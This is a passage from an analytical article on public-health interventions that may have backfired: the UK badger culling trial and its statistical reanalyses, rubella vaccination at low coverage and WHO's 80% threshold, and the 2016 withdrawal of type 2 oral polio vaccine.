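So the critics' model makes the evidence for culling look weaker, but it also makes a cull of 100 square km look better on balance than the original model does. Torgerson and colleagues would not accept that reading, because they conclude that the trial shows no effect in either direction.

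### Too few areas

The critics also object that the original model overfits, meaning that it has so many adjustable parameters that it fits chance patterns in the data. It has 13 parameters for 20 data points. The critics compare models using AICc, a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. For the rings, the original model scores 196.0, while a much simpler one with no culling effect scores 144.5.

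This is good evidence that the original model has many parameters for the amount of data, but weaker evidence that culling had no effect. Leaving out a real effect can improve a model's predictions when the data measure that effect poorly. The simpler model also drops the triplets within which the trial assigned treatments, so it loses the comparison between similar, neighbouring areas that the design was meant to provide.

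Mills and colleagues also used Bayesian models, which give a probability for each possible size of effect. The better-fitting versions gave probabilities of 93 to 98% that culling increased breakdowns in the rings. *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, a reply by Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), reported errors in five of the eight models. Three of the five should have fixed θ at 1 but did not because of coding errors. Correcting one of these three reduced its estimate from 26.6 to 9.7%. However, one model whose results the reply confirmed leaves out the triplets and still estimates an increase of about 24%, with a 94% probability of harm, although its interval includes zero. Overfitting to the triplets therefore cannot fully explain the original result.

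The two sides also disagree about which breakdowns to count. Neither has found an effect on total breakdowns, which include herds where an animal tested positive but inspectors could not confirm the disease. Torgerson and colleagues argue that these herds belong in the analysis because the skin test almost never gives a false positive, while ordinary meat inspection detects only about 46% of infected animals. If they are right, the benefit and the harm become doubtful. Godfray and colleagues regard the choice as unresolved because the best measure depends on how often each test is wrong and how common the disease is.

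The trial was expensive and covered a lot of land, but it had only ten pairs of areas to compare. Its rings contained about 1,850 herds, but the scientists randomised areas rather than herds, and herds in the same area are not independent because they share badgers, neighbours and cattle dealers. With so few pairs, reasonable choices about a single coefficient can change the estimated effect from a clear harm to a possible benefit.

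### The 2025 review

In December 2024 the government asked a panel led by the biologist Charles Godfray to update its 2018 review of the evidence, and the panel submitted its update in August 2025. Bernard Silverman, who had not been on the earlier panel, replaced Donnelly as its statistician after she stepped down. The new panel accepted that rates are a more natural measure than counts, but it argued that the same reasoning should have led Torgerson and colleagues to model the odds that a herd has a breakdown.

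The panel's quasi-binomial model does this. It treats each herd as either having a breakdown or not, compares the odds with those from before the trial, and allows for extra variation between areas. Culling multiplied the odds of a breakdown by 0.75. The unculled areas had 37.7 breakdowns per 100 herds, or odds of 0.605. Multiplying those odds by 0.75 and converting back gives about 31 per 100, a reduction of 17.5%, with an interval from 3.1 to 30.3%. The model is a simplification, because a herd can have more than one breakdown in several years, but it avoids the implausible value of θ without losing the triplets. The panel concluded that the trial provides evidence of a benefit, though weaker than the first analyses suggested.

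The panel ran this analysis only on the land inside the trial areas, not on the surrounding rings, where the alleged backfire took place. It reports the original finding of more breakdowns around the culls in the first two years and says only that the scientists "hypothesised" perturbation as the cause. The best compromise between the two methods therefore supports the benefit inside the trial areas but does not change the evidence of harm around them.

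The panel reviews evidence from the culls that farmers' groups carried out from 2013. After four years in Gloucestershire, breakdowns had fallen both inside the cull area and in the surrounding buffer zone. In Somerset, there was no clear change in the buffer zone. After two years in Dorset, results inside the cull area were inconclusive, but confirmed breakdowns had fallen in the buffer zone. None of these buffer zones showed an increase like the 29% found in the trial. But these culls were not randomized, and the government introduced other measures against the disease at the same time, which could have hidden a modest increase.

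A smaller project in Northern Ireland also found no sign of perturbation. Between 2014 and 2018, staff trapped badgers across 100 square km of County Down, killed those that tested positive and vaccinated the rest. Smith and Budgey (2025), in *Bovine tuberculosis model validation against a field study of badger vaccination*, had used a simulation to predict the results, and its predictions depended strongly on whether perturbation occurred. When they reran it without perturbation, its predictions were similar to the field results. But removing only infected badgers leaves most of a social group in place, so the project does not show what happens after a cull that aims to remove 70% of badgers.

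Genetic evidence supports part of the proposed mechanism. Researchers sequenced 1,442 samples of the bacterium from cattle and badgers in the trial areas and estimated that badgers infected cattle about twice as often as cattle infected badgers. Transmission within each species was much more common than transmission between them. Disturbed badgers could therefore infect more cattle, but the sequences do not show that they did.

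The reactive culls, the changes in badgers' behaviour and the timing together make some early harm more likely than not. The size of that harm is very uncertain, and it may have been too small to outweigh the benefit inside the culled areas. The trial therefore meets the conditions for serious evidence about a backfire, but does not establish that one occurred.

### Policy without a settled answer

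Governments have drawn opposite conclusions from the trial. The one in office when it ended decided against culling, but its successor, elected in 2010, began farmer-led culls that had killed 247,278 badgers by July 2025. The most comprehensive analysis of these culls found that confirmed breakdowns fell by 56% in culled areas, but Godfray's panel stresses that this figure reflects the combined effect of culling and other measures. From 2017, farmers in these areas also had to use a more sensitive blood test in herds with confirmed breakdowns, which found thousands of infected cattle that would otherwise have stayed on farms. The panel thinks culling probably contributed, but no statistical method can determine how much.

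England has stopped culling badgers to control tuberculosis. The last licences ended in 2026, and by early November nobody had culled a badger for that purpose that year, according to FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026). On 5 November the government adopted a strategy to eradicate the disease by 2038, with a cattle vaccine planned for 2030. The law still allows culling, and the strategy recommends a framework for future decisions on it, as Headwaters Wire's *Government adopts strategy to make England bovine TB-free by 2038* (2026) reports. Later that month Wales ruled out a mass cull, although ShootingUK's *Wales rules out mass badger cull* (2026) reports that a pilot scheme to remove badgers could begin in 2027.

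England also plans to vaccinate badgers in priority areas. In experiments, vaccination did not make badgers range more widely, so it should avoid the harm that perturbation might cause. But it is slower than culling, and there is much less evidence about its effect on cattle. The only large field trial designed to measure that effect compared vaccination with continued culling in seven Irish counties between 2011 and 2017. In five of them, vaccination controlled the disease in cattle no worse than culling did.

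## Rubella vaccination at low coverage

A vaccine can backfire even if it protects everyone who receives it. Rubella, or German measles, is the best-understood example. A child who catches it usually has a mild fever and a rash, or no symptoms at all. A woman who catches it early in pregnancy may lose the baby, or the baby may have congenital rubella syndrome, a set of birth defects that includes deafness, cataracts, heart defects and delayed development. Infection in the first eight to ten weeks of pregnancy can cause multiple abnormalities in 90% of cases, according to *Report from the World Health Organization's immunization and vaccines-related implementation research advisory committee* (Lambach, Silal and colleagues, 2024).

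One rubella infection or one successful vaccine dose gives lifelong immunity. Where the virus circulates freely, most girls catch it in childhood and are immune before they can become pregnant. Vaccinating some children slows the spread, so unvaccinated children are exposed later. Fewer people catch rubella, but more of those who do may be pregnant.

### How partial coverage raises the age at infection

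A standard epidemic model shows when this happens. It assumes that births equal deaths, people live L years on average, and everyone mixes evenly. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. Effective coverage, p, is the share of newborns whom the vaccine makes immune. If the vaccine immunizes 95% of the children who receive it, an effective coverage of 80% requires vaccinating 84% of children.

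When rubella has settled at a steady level, each case infects exactly one other person. It would infect R₀ people if everyone were susceptible, so the susceptible share of the population must be 1/R₀. That share must also hold steady. Each year unvaccinated births add (1 − p)/L to it. Infection removes λ/R₀, where λ is a susceptible person's yearly risk of infection, and death removes 1/(LR₀). So

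(1 − p)/L = λ/R₀ + 1/(LR₀)

which rearranges to

λ = (R₀(1 − p) − 1)/L

The average age at infection is roughly 1/λ. With L = 60 and R₀ = 10, it is just under 7 years without a vaccine and 15 years at 50% coverage. If coverage reaches 1 − 1/R₀, which is 90% here, λ falls to zero and the virus dies out.

An unvaccinated person reaches age a without catching rubella with probability e^(−λa). The share of a whole birth cohort that catches it between the ages of 15 and 45 is therefore

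(1 − p)(e^(−15λ) − e^(−45λ))

Higher coverage shrinks the first factor, because fewer people lack protection. But it can increase the second, because more of those people are still susceptible when they turn 15. With R₀ = 10 and no vaccine, λ is 0.15 and the share infected between 15 and 45 is 0.105 − 0.001, or 0.104. At 50% coverage, λ is 0.067 and the second factor rises to 0.318, so the share is half of that, or 0.159. Total infections before age 45 fall by more than half, but those between 15 and 45 rise by about half. The harm spills over onto unvaccinated people, whose risk of infection between those ages triples.

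The table gives the share of a birth cohort infected between 15 and 45, with L = 60.

| Effective coverage | R₀ = 3 | R₀ = 6 | R₀ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.383 | 0.263 | 0.104 |
| 50% | 0.098 | 0.192 | 0.159 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.061 |

With R₀ = 10, coverage has to exceed about 72% before the vaccine does more good than harm. The threshold is about 81% if R₀ is 12, 56% if it is 8 and 20% if it is 6. If R₀ is 3, any coverage helps. Without a vaccine, congenital rubella is most common where the virus spreads slowly, because more women reach adulthood without having had it. Partial vaccination is therefore riskiest where there is the least congenital rubella to prevent.

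The calculation leaves a lot out. It ignores deaths before 45 when it counts infections, although the formula for λ assumes that people die at the same rate at every age. It counts men as well as women, and assumes that a woman of 44 is as likely to be pregnant as a woman of 25. It also ignores the fact that people mix more with others of their own age.

It also describes a steady state that takes decades to reach. Frey (2024), in *Congenital Rubella Syndrome Does Not Increase with Introduction of Rubella-Containing Vaccine*, simulated what happens before then in a population of one million with birth and death rates typical of sub-Saharan Africa. At every level of coverage, harm to pregnancies fell at first. Any increase came only about 15 years later, when children who had avoided both the vaccine and the virus reached childbearing age, so a ten-year evaluation would miss it.

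### The Greek epidemic of 1993

Modellers had described the effect by 1981. In 1983, Roy Anderson and Robert May estimated that England needed 55% coverage to avoid it, according to the history of the research in *Modelling to inform rubella vaccine introduction* (Ferrari, Vynnycky and Winter). *Quantitative investigations of different vaccination policies* (Anderson and Grenfell, 1986) compared one-, two- and three-stage programmes for the United Kingdom.

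Greece, meanwhile, was vaccinating a minority of its children without any plan. The combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella went on sale there around 1975. From 1977 leading paediatricians recommended it for children aged 15 months, and private doctors began to give it. The health ministry classed rubella vaccination as optional, and public clinics offered it only to girls aged 10 to 14, on request. The ministry did not make it compulsory for one-year-olds until 1989. Panagiotopoulos, Antoniadou and Valassi-Adam (1999), in *Increase in congenital rubella occurrence after immunisation in Greece*, found 18 surveys that together indicate coverage stayed below 50% throughout the 1980s.

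As a consequence, more pregnant women in Athens became susceptible to rubella. Blood tests showed that 12% were susceptible in the early 1970s, 11% in 1980, 24% in the later 1980s and 36% in 1990–91. A major epidemic followed in 1993. Of the patients who came to health services in and around Athens, 64% were 15 or older. Their average age was 17, compared with an average age at infection of 8.5 in the early 1960s.

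The births of affected babies followed the epidemic by six or seven months. Doctors confirmed 25 cases of congenital rubella, or 24.6 per 100,000 births, all serious. At least seven of the babies died during the year-long investigation. Greek records contain only three congenital cases from 1983, the year of the country's largest recorded rubella epidemic.

The earlier records are poor, which makes this apparent backfire less certain. Greece had no surveillance system for congenital rubella. After the 1983 epidemic, the ministry asked key health services about it and concluded that infections in pregnancy had caused no problems, yet doctors had reported those three cases. Panagiotopoulos and colleagues accept that many earlier cases went unrecorded, but think an epidemic on the scale of 1993 is unlikely to have gone unmentioned. They are probably right about Greece, although 24.6 cases per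 100,000 births is low compared with the 80 to 400 seen in other countries during epidemic years before vaccination.

As a rough check, the steady-state model implies that coverage would have to be about 45% for the average age at infection to rise from 8.5 to 17. That figure agrees well with the Greek surveys. At that coverage, however, infections between ages 15 and 45 would rise by only about 15% in the long run. Most of the jump in 1993 must then have come from the timing of the epidemic, gaps in the earlier records, or both.

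Lessler and Metcalf (2013) suggest in *Balancing Evidence and Uncertainty when Considering Rubella Vaccine Introduction* that the increases reported in Greece and in Costa Rica, the other suspected case, were single bad years within an overall decline. They base this on their model, not on a count of Greek cases. Greece's birth rate was also falling, which raises the age at infection even without a vaccine.

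The blood tests are better evidence than the case counts. A threefold rise in susceptibility among pregnant women made an epidemic far more dangerous to their babies, and low vaccination coverage is the most likely main cause of that rise. Vaccination therefore probably made the 1993 epidemic worse. Whether it harmed more babies than it protected between 1975 and 1993 is unknown.

### The 80% rule

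In 2000 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised countries to introduce rubella vaccine only if they could reach at least 80% of children. Health workers usually give it in the same injection as measles vaccine, so WHO used measles coverage as a proxy for the rubella coverage a country would achieve.

In 2010, WHO's independent vaccine advisers, known as SAGE, loosened the rule so that countries could qualify through a mass vaccination campaign as well as through routine appointments. SAGE also told countries to start with a catch-up campaign for all children up to about 15, which immunises many of the girls whom the age shift would otherwise endanger. It reaffirmed this advice in 2020.

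The 80% threshold came from high estimates of R₀. Most early estimates were European and lay between 6 and 12, but blood tests suggested 11 in Ethiopia and 16 in the Gambia, and modellers relied on those two for poor countries. The Vaccine Impact Modelling Consortium, whose members later helped to overturn the threshold, says it assumed an R₀ above 8 (VIMC 2024). In the simple model above, an R₀ of 12 gives a break-even coverage of 81%. The threshold was a reasonable precaution given what WHO knew in 2000.

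By 2013 the case for the rule was less clear. Lessler and Metcalf estimated R₀ from laboratory-confirmed cases in 40 African countries and got a median of 5.2, with 90% of countries between 4.0 and 6.7. They still supported the rule, because they wanted to be confident of a benefit even where R₀ was uncertain, and because once their model allowed for people mixing more with others of their own age, low coverage could increase congenital rubella even in countries with low birth rates. But the rule was very cautious. In one of their examples, a country with 60% coverage and 33 births per 1,000 people would benefit from vaccination if its R₀ was 6.8 or lower, and on their estimates about 95% of African countries had an R₀ in that range.

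The researchers were much more worried about places like Somalia, which had 46% coverage and 43 births per 1,000 people. They thought the vaccine carried some risk there even with the most intensive campaigns they modelled.

### Why the advisers dropped it

Newer estimates of R₀ are lower still. A global review published in 2022 put it below 5 in most African and Asian settings, and typically between 2 and 3. In Nigeria, researchers estimated values from 2.5 to 6.5 across the states, using blood samples from about 40,000 women and children. The coverage needed to avoid an increase in congenital rubella ranged from zero to 76%, so 80% was more than any state required.

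Low coverage can still do harm in some places. At their existing coverage and without campaigns, 13 Nigerian states would eventually have had more cases than with no vaccine, although the country as a whole would have had fewer. In Frey's simulations, the effect of 60% coverage depended on R₀. The long-run combined rate of miscarriages, stillbirths and birth defects fell from about 4 to 2 per 1,000 births when R₀ was 3, stayed level when it was 5, and rose from 1 to 2 when it was 7. The title of his paper therefore overstates his results. He argues that high values of R₀ are unlikely in the countries concerned, and that a large reduction now is worth a small risk of an increase in 15 years or more.

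Delaying vaccination was also becoming riskier because birth rates were falling. When children make up less of the population, the virus spreads more slowly and women are more likely to reach adulthood without immunity. Ferrari and colleagues found that, without vaccination, each 10% fall in the birth rate raises the rate of congenital rubella by around 10%. The earlier comparison assumed that conditions without vaccination would stay the same, so it understated the benefit of vaccinating.

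By the end of 2023, 19 countries had still not introduced rubella vaccine. Two groups of modellers, using different models, simulated 17 ways of introducing it in each country. All 17 reduced total cases over 30 years in every country, including Somalia. With a catch-up campaign followed by a campaign for young children every four years, average cases did not rise above the no-vaccine level in any year, even if the campaigns reached only 60% of children. With routine vaccination alone, annual cases could exceed that level in six of the 19 countries after 16 years or more.

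In the summer of 2024, a WHO committee that reviews modelling methods judged the Nigerian and sub-Saharan work sound and supported the plan for the 19-country study. It warned that national models would probably be too optimistic because they average over districts with poor coverage. In September, SAGE dropped the coverage threshold and recommended the vaccine for every country. WHO's *Meeting of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization, September 2024* (2024) calls the old threshold "overly conservative" and describes it as an obstacle, based on a theoretical risk, to reducing existing harm.

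SAGE no longer requires countries to prove in advance that they can reach enough children, but countries still have to keep reaching enough children for decades. SAGE kept the catch-up campaign and told countries to continue follow-up campaigns until routine coverage reaches 90%. It also asked for monitoring so that health authorities can act if cases begin to rise in a particular area.

This is the weakest part of the new policy. Twelve of the 19 countries have fragile institutions or are affected by conflict. Between 2017 and 2023, 18 of the 19 ran a nationwide measles campaign, but surveys confirmed coverage of at least 80% in only eight. The 60% scenarios are somewhat reassuring, but they don't show what happens if war prevents a campaign altogether. A 30-year total can also hide a rise that begins in year 20 and continues after year 30. The case for dropping the rule is still strong,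 because the reduction is large and early, while a later increase is uncertain and governments have years to prevent it.

### What waiting cost

Lebo, Vynnycky and colleagues (2025), in *Estimated Current and Future Congenital Rubella Syndrome Incidence*, estimate that 24,000 babies were born with congenital rubella syndrome in 2019 in the 19 countries without the rubella vaccine, three-quarters of the world total. If none of these countries introduced the vaccine, they would have about 1.03 million cases between 2025 and 2055. Introducing it in 2025 with the recommended campaigns would prevent about 986,000 of them, or roughly 33,000 a year.

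These figures are very uncertain. The estimate for Nigeria in 2019 is 9,719 cases, but its 95% interval runs from fewer than 10 to 25,102. Estimates from different models of Nigeria without the vaccine range from about 2,500 to 13,700 cases a year. Few countries look for the syndrome systematically, and in 2024 countries reported only 611 cases worldwide, against a modelled total of almost 27,000.

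The 80% rule caused at most part of this harm. By the end of 2023, nine of the 19 countries, including Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had met the threshold through routine vaccination or campaigns. Lebo and colleagues' country estimates, added together, put about 19,800 of the 24,000 cases in 2019 in those nine countries and about 3,900 in the ten that still fell short. The rule could have held back some of the nine earlier, since the published figures give only each country's latest campaign and some may have qualified only recently.

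Money and war also delayed vaccination. The combined measles and rubella vaccine costs about twice as much as measles vaccine alone, although delivery accounts for most of the expense of vaccination. But fear of the age shift clearly mattered. *Impact of birth rate, seasonality and transmission rate on minimum levels* (Metcalf and colleagues, 2012) gives it as the reason many countries did not vaccinate. Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, follows WHO's recommendations, so the threshold probably affected funding too.

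Nobody has calculated how many cases the rule caused by delaying vaccination. The total depends on when each country would otherwise have started, and on whether it would have run the catch-up campaigns that SAGE added in 2010. If the rule was the only obstacle in the ten countries that had not qualified, each year of delay caused up to about 3,900 cases at 2019 rates. If the rule also delayed vaccination in the larger countries, the annual number was several times higher. Either figure is far above the 25 cases confirmed in Greece, although the populations are much larger and the Greek count missed milder cases.

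The rule may also have done some good. In 2011 WHO combined it with advice to introduce the vaccine wherever coverage was high enough. Dahlke, Dautel and colleagues, in *Progress Toward Rubella and Congenital Rubella Syndrome Elimination*, credit that recommendation with speeding up the vaccine's adoption. The number of countries using the vaccine rose from 132 in 2012 to 179 in 2024, and modelled cases worldwide fell from about 101,000 to 27,000 a year. The mistake was keeping a single threshold long after the estimates behind it had changed.

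At the end of 2024, 15 countries with about 21 million children aged between one and two had yet to introduce the vaccine. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, two of the largest of these countries, were due to introduce it in 2025 and 2026.

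## The 2016 withdrawal of type 2 oral polio vaccine

In April 2016, 155 countries and territories stopped giving children a live vaccine against type 2 polio, because the vaccine had become the only source of the disease. Over the next eight years, outbreaks of type 2 polio paralysed about ten times as many children as they had in a similar period before the withdrawal. As with rubella, the danger arose because vaccinators had not reached some children, and it took several years to become obvious.

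### How the vaccine protects and how it can cause polio

Poliovirus has three types. Most infections cause no symptoms, but type 1 paralyses about one in 200 of the people it infects and type 2 about one in 2,000. The oral vaccine contains weakened live viruses that multiply in the gut and build immunity there, so a vaccinated child is less likely to catch the virus later or pass it on. Vaccinated children also shed the weakened virus, which can immunise others who swallow it. The alternative, an injected vaccine made from killed virus, protects a child against paralysis but gives little immunity in the gut. Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016), in *Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation*, cite Israel, where wild type 1 virus spread in 2013 and 2014 without paralysing anyone, because most people had received the injected vaccine.

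The weakened virus mutates as it multiplies and can regain the power to paralyse. *Type 2 poliovirus detection after global withdrawal of trivalent oral vaccine* reports that this happens in about one or two of every million people vaccinated. The virus can also revert while passing from child to child and start an outbreak of vaccine-derived polio. As with rubella, the virus dies out if enough people are immune, which means more than 80% where R₀ is 5 and more than 90% where it is 10. Where fewer are immune, it can circulate long enough to become as dangerous as the wild virus. Laboratories track these changes by sequencing a part of the genome that changes by about 1.1% a year. They class a type 2 virus as vaccine-derived once it differs from the vaccine by more than 0.6%, which takes roughly half a year of spread (Wassilak, Mohamed and Bigouette, 2025, *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio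 Eradication During 2014–2024*).

By 2016 the case for dropping type 2 from the oral vaccine was strong. The last wild type 2 case was in India in 1999, and an international commission certified the wild virus as eradicated in 2015. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's page *OPV Cessation* attributes over 90% of cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks to the type 2 component, and up to 38% of the cases that the vaccine caused directly. The component also interfered with the immune response to types 1 and 3.

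Planners already had an example from northern Nigeria of what could follow when a poorly vaccinated population reduced its use of type 2 vaccine without stopping altogether. Few children there received routine vaccines, and from 2006 most mass campaigns used oral vaccines without type 2 to target the remaining wild viruses. Only 11 of the 34 campaigns between March 2005 and June 2014 included type 2. Nigeria reported 403 cases of vaccine-derived type 2 polio between 2005 and 2011.

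### Two weeks in April

GPEI, a partnership whose members include WHO, UNICEF and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), coordinated the switch between 17 April and 1 May 2016. Countries replaced the trivalent oral vaccine, which covers all three types, with a bivalent one for types 1 and 3. They switched together because the vaccine virus could spread from a country still using type 2 vaccine to neighbours that had stopped. Before the switch, high-risk countries ran extra campaigns with the trivalent vaccine to raise immunity. Afterwards, GPEI kept a stockpile of type 2 oral vaccine for use only against outbreaks.

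GPEI had set readiness criteria in advance. *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024), which GPEI commissioned, compared these criteria with what happened. The table gives the main criteria.

| Criterion | Situation at the switch | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Wild type 2 virus eradicated | Certification in September 2015 | Yes |
| Enough bivalent vaccine | No shortages | Yes |
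| No persistent vaccine-derived type 2 outbreak | Report of virus in Borno, Nigeria, on 28 April 2016 | Unclear |
| At least one injected dose in every country using oral vaccine | About half of the necessary supply | No |
| Stockpile of 750 million type 2 doses | 519 million doses | No |
| Surveillance good enough to find all type 2 outbreaks | Hidden outbreaks in Somalia, Syria and the Philippines | No |
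| All trivalent vaccine destroyed within three months | Stocks left in several countries | No |

The evaluation's main text describes the third criterion as largely met, because every other known outbreak had ended, but its annex marks the criterion as not met. Under the rule, an outbreak between March and September 2015 would have delayed the switch by at least a year, but GPEI had not decided what to do about a later one. The Borno result arrived when the switch was already under way.

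The plan also called for high immunity to type 2 everywhere but did not define "high". National estimates of immunity were too high and hid pockets of unprotected children. Modellers disagreed at first about the extra vaccination campaigns. According to *Review of poliovirus modeling performed from 2000 to 2019*, one group initially advised caution about them because its model left out the type 2 virus that routine vaccination was already spreading.

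GPEI knew by 2015 that there would not be enough injected vaccine, but went ahead with the withdrawal. If it had waited, the type 2 oral vaccine would have continued to paralyse some children. Duintjer Tebbens and colleagues pointed out that a postponement could also have caused shortages, because manufacturers were preparing to stop making the trivalent vaccine.

### The toll

Molodecky and Sutter published their final evaluation in September 2024. In the eight years after the switch, vaccine-derived type 2 virus paralysed more than 3,300 children in 43 countries, compared with 318 cases in 15 countries between January 2010 and April 2016. Over those eight years, GPEI spent more than $1.8 billion responding to outbreaks.

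The evaluators describe this as a tenfold increase, but the earlier period is shorter. The annual average rose roughly eightfold, from about 50 cases to just over 400. The earlier period also leaves out most of the Nigerian epidemic. Judging by Wassilak and colleagues' figures, the worldwide average between 2005 and 2013 was about 70 cases a year, so the increase from that level would be about sixfold.

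The switch also prevented some paralysis, because children no longer received type 2 vaccine routinely. The evaluators estimated that the trivalent vaccine directly caused 200 to 400 cases a year. If type 2 accounted for 38% of them, it would have directly caused between 600 and 1,200 cases over eight years without the switch. Outbreaks at the earlier rate would have added about 400, for a rough total of 1,000 to 1,600 children paralysed, compared with more than 3,300 with the switch. GPEI's page could also mean that type 2 alone caused 200 direct cases a year, which would raise the total without the switch to 2,000. The covid pandemic also disrupted vaccination and might have caused more outbreaks even without the switch. The switch therefore probably backfired in the strict sense, but the net harm was considerably smaller than a tenfold rise suggests.

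Cases peaked at 1,082 in 2020. A global table from July 2026, posted by the Czech public health institute SZÚ (2026), lists 396 type 2 cases in 2023, 448 in 2024, 227 in 2025 and 65 so far in 2026. Adding the 2025 and 2026 cases to Wassilak and colleagues' count of 3,664 for 2017 to 2024 brings the total since the switch to nearly 4,000. Progress may have slowed this year, as the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2026) counted 66 vaccine-derived cases of all types worldwide by mid-2026, compared with 70 at the same point in 2025.

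### How weak campaigns started new outbreaks

After the switch, the main tool for stopping a type 2 outbreak was the same live vaccine that countries had just withdrawn. If a campaign quickly reaches nearly every child in an area, both the outbreak virus and the vaccine virus run out of people to infect. If it misses many children, the vaccine virus can spread among them and regain the ability to cause paralysis. Recently vaccinated children can also carry the vaccine virus outside the campaign area. If a new outbreak results, stopping it requires another campaign with the same vaccine.

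This feedback loop became more dangerous each year because children born after the switch had no gut immunity to type 2. By 2020 they made up about four-fifths of children under five. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020), in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Outbreaks*, counted 31 active type 2 outbreaks between July 2019 and February 2020, 18 of them from newly emerged strains.

Pakistan and Syria stopped their first outbreaks quickly with large campaigns that used both oral and injected vaccine. Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of the Congo did not, and the virus spread to their neighbours. One strain that emerged in Nigeria in July 2020 caused more than 760 cases in 15 countries. In the Congo, the evaluators counted 26 separate strains, 22 of them from type 2 vaccine that the country itself had used.

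Vaccine shortages weakened the campaigns when they needed to be larger. Manufacturers had stopped producing type 2 vaccine in bulk, partly because of strict rules to prevent the virus from escaping. By mid-2017 GPEI had halved the recommended number of vaccination rounds and the number of children each should reach. Between the third and fourth years after the switch, cases rose from 84 in seven countries to 544 in 21, yet countries used about 110 million doses in both years. In the fourth year, 42% of detections were in parts of a country that its recent campaigns had not covered, and 26% were in places that at least two campaigns had covered. For 44% of detections, the next campaign came more than three months after GPEI headquarters learned of the virus.

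GPEI justified the smaller campaigns by stressing to countries that the vaccine could start new outbreaks. This made some governments reluctant to use it at all, and many waited for a genetically more stable version, the novel vaccine, which became available in March 2021. The novel vaccine helped less than they had hoped. By March 2025, poor response campaigns had produced 51 new strains from the old vaccine and 19 from the novel one. Supply of the novel vaccine has since improved. GPEI's *Polio News* (2026) reported in February that WHO had approved another manufacturer, which expects to make 600 million doses a year.

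Mistakes did less harm in countries with good routine vaccination. In Egypt, where more than 95% of children receive their routine vaccines, type 2 virus circulated for about two years from 2020 and turned up in sewage across the country, but paralysed nobody.

### What the models predicted

Alleman and colleagues reported that outbreaks had exceeded forecasts, which had predicted a decline towards zero within four years. Those forecasts assumed that countries would control any outbreak quickly. The planners had expected about three outbreaks in the first year and fewer each year after. According to the evaluators, they were nearly right about the outbreaks that began with vaccine from before the switch. They did not anticipate that countries would fail to stop those outbreaks.

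In a June 2016 companion paper, the modellers Duintjer Tebbens, Hampton and Thompson (2016) had warned that without an aggressive response, an outbreak would probably spread to every area with low immunity, and that the emergency vaccine could create new outbreak strains. But their group's most prominent estimate had been a reassuring 94% chance of success if countries followed its recommendations for outbreak response.

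Thompson, Kalkowska and Badizadegan (2023), in *Looking back at prospective modeling of outbreak response strategies*, reran the model from the actual conditions at the end of 2016. The recommended response was at least four rounds of vaccination, each reaching 80% of children, across a wide region wherever the virus spread easily. The realistic response had two rounds, with two more if the virus persisted, and reached as few as 15% of children in the worst areas. They ran each scenario 100 times and counted how often type 2 virus had disappeared by the end of 2026. It disappeared in 87 to 89% of runs with the recommended response, which averaged 354 outbreak cases, and in 34% with the realistic response, which averaged about 14,000.

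A better vaccine could not fully make up for weak campaigns. If the novel vaccine had been available from the start and never reverted, the chance of success with the realistic response would have been 64%. If it sometimes reverted, as it has in practice, the chance would have been 33%, about the same as with the old vaccine.

The original 94% was therefore a conditional forecast, and planners also needed to know how likely the condition was. If q is the probability that countries respond as recommended, the overall chance of success on the later estimates is about

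0.88q + 0.34(1 − q)

If countries had a 50% chance of following the advice, the chance of success would be 61%. For an 80% chance of success, planners would have needed to be about 85% confident that countries would follow it. Northern Nigeria's poor campaigns in the years up to 2010 gave little reason for such confidence.

These results come from the group that made the recommendations, so it has an interest in showing that they would have worked. The recommended response may also have been impossible in places such as Somalia, where conflict kept vaccinators away from many children. But the much larger responses in Pakistan and Syria suggest that the campaigns elsewhere could have been better.

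### Early verdicts of success

The first assessments were favourable. Researchers tested stool and sewage from 112 countries in the 15 months after the switch and found that type 2 vaccine virus had disappeared rapidly from most places. In *Study shows “the switch” was a success, but challenges remain*, Roland Sutter, then at WHO and later one of the two evaluators, argued that these results "validate the GPEI decision", although he acknowledged that outbreaks in Nigeria, the Congo and the Horn of Africa were proving hard to stop. *Progress Toward Poliovirus Containment Implementation* (2018) described the switch as having gone "without major issues in most countries", but also recorded that 11 countries had needed 126 million doses of emergency vaccine. But in *Lessons From Globally Coordinated Cessation of Serotype 2 Oral Poliovirus Vaccine*, Thompson and Duintjer Tebbens (2017) judged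 that it was too early to tell after six months.

The tests were accurate but came too soon, when most young children still had immunity from the trivalent vaccine and so the virus had relatively few people to infect. The evaluators believe a formal review after two or three years could have led GPEI to change course before the virus became established. GPEI had not planned such a review or defined what would count as failure.

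### Was it the decision or the execution?

In their April 2024 draft, *Evaluation of the Switch from trivalent Oral Poliovirus Vaccine (tOPV)*, Molodecky and Sutter called the switch "an unqualified failure" and blamed the "inability or unwillingness" of GPEI's leaders to recognise the problem. Leslie Roberts wrote in a news story about the draft, *‘Unqualified failure’ in polio vaccine policy left thousands of kids paralyzed*, that the decision was well-intentioned but had backfired. The final version of the evaluation softened the verdict to "a failure" and dropped "unwillingness", but it also removed the draft's praise for the "excellent planning and implementation" of the switch and attributed some of the problems to a lack of readiness.

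Both versions mostly blame the failure to stop outbreaks and say little against the decision to withdraw the vaccine. GPEI's reply goes further, accepting shortcomings in the measures meant to reduce the risk but defending the decision as based on the best evidence at the time. It also said that cases were continuing to decline in 2024, which turned out to be wrong for the year as a whole. Other critics blame GPEI's overall approach. In the Associated Press's *The world nearly beat polio*, insiders complained of mismanagement, falsified vaccination records and loyalty to an outdated strategy and a problematic oral vaccine.

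Sutter had defended the switch while at WHO, and the CDC, a GPEI partner, paid for the evaluation. Both facts might make the evaluators more willing to blame the execution than the decision. Their evidence does support the claim that better campaigns would have prevented most of the harm. But GPEI also chose to proceed in April 2016 without enough injected vaccine, a full stockpile or a clear standard for immunity. It would eventually have had to withdraw the type 2 vaccine to eradicate polio, but it was probably wrong to do so before the countries at highest risk had shown that they could stop an outbreak.

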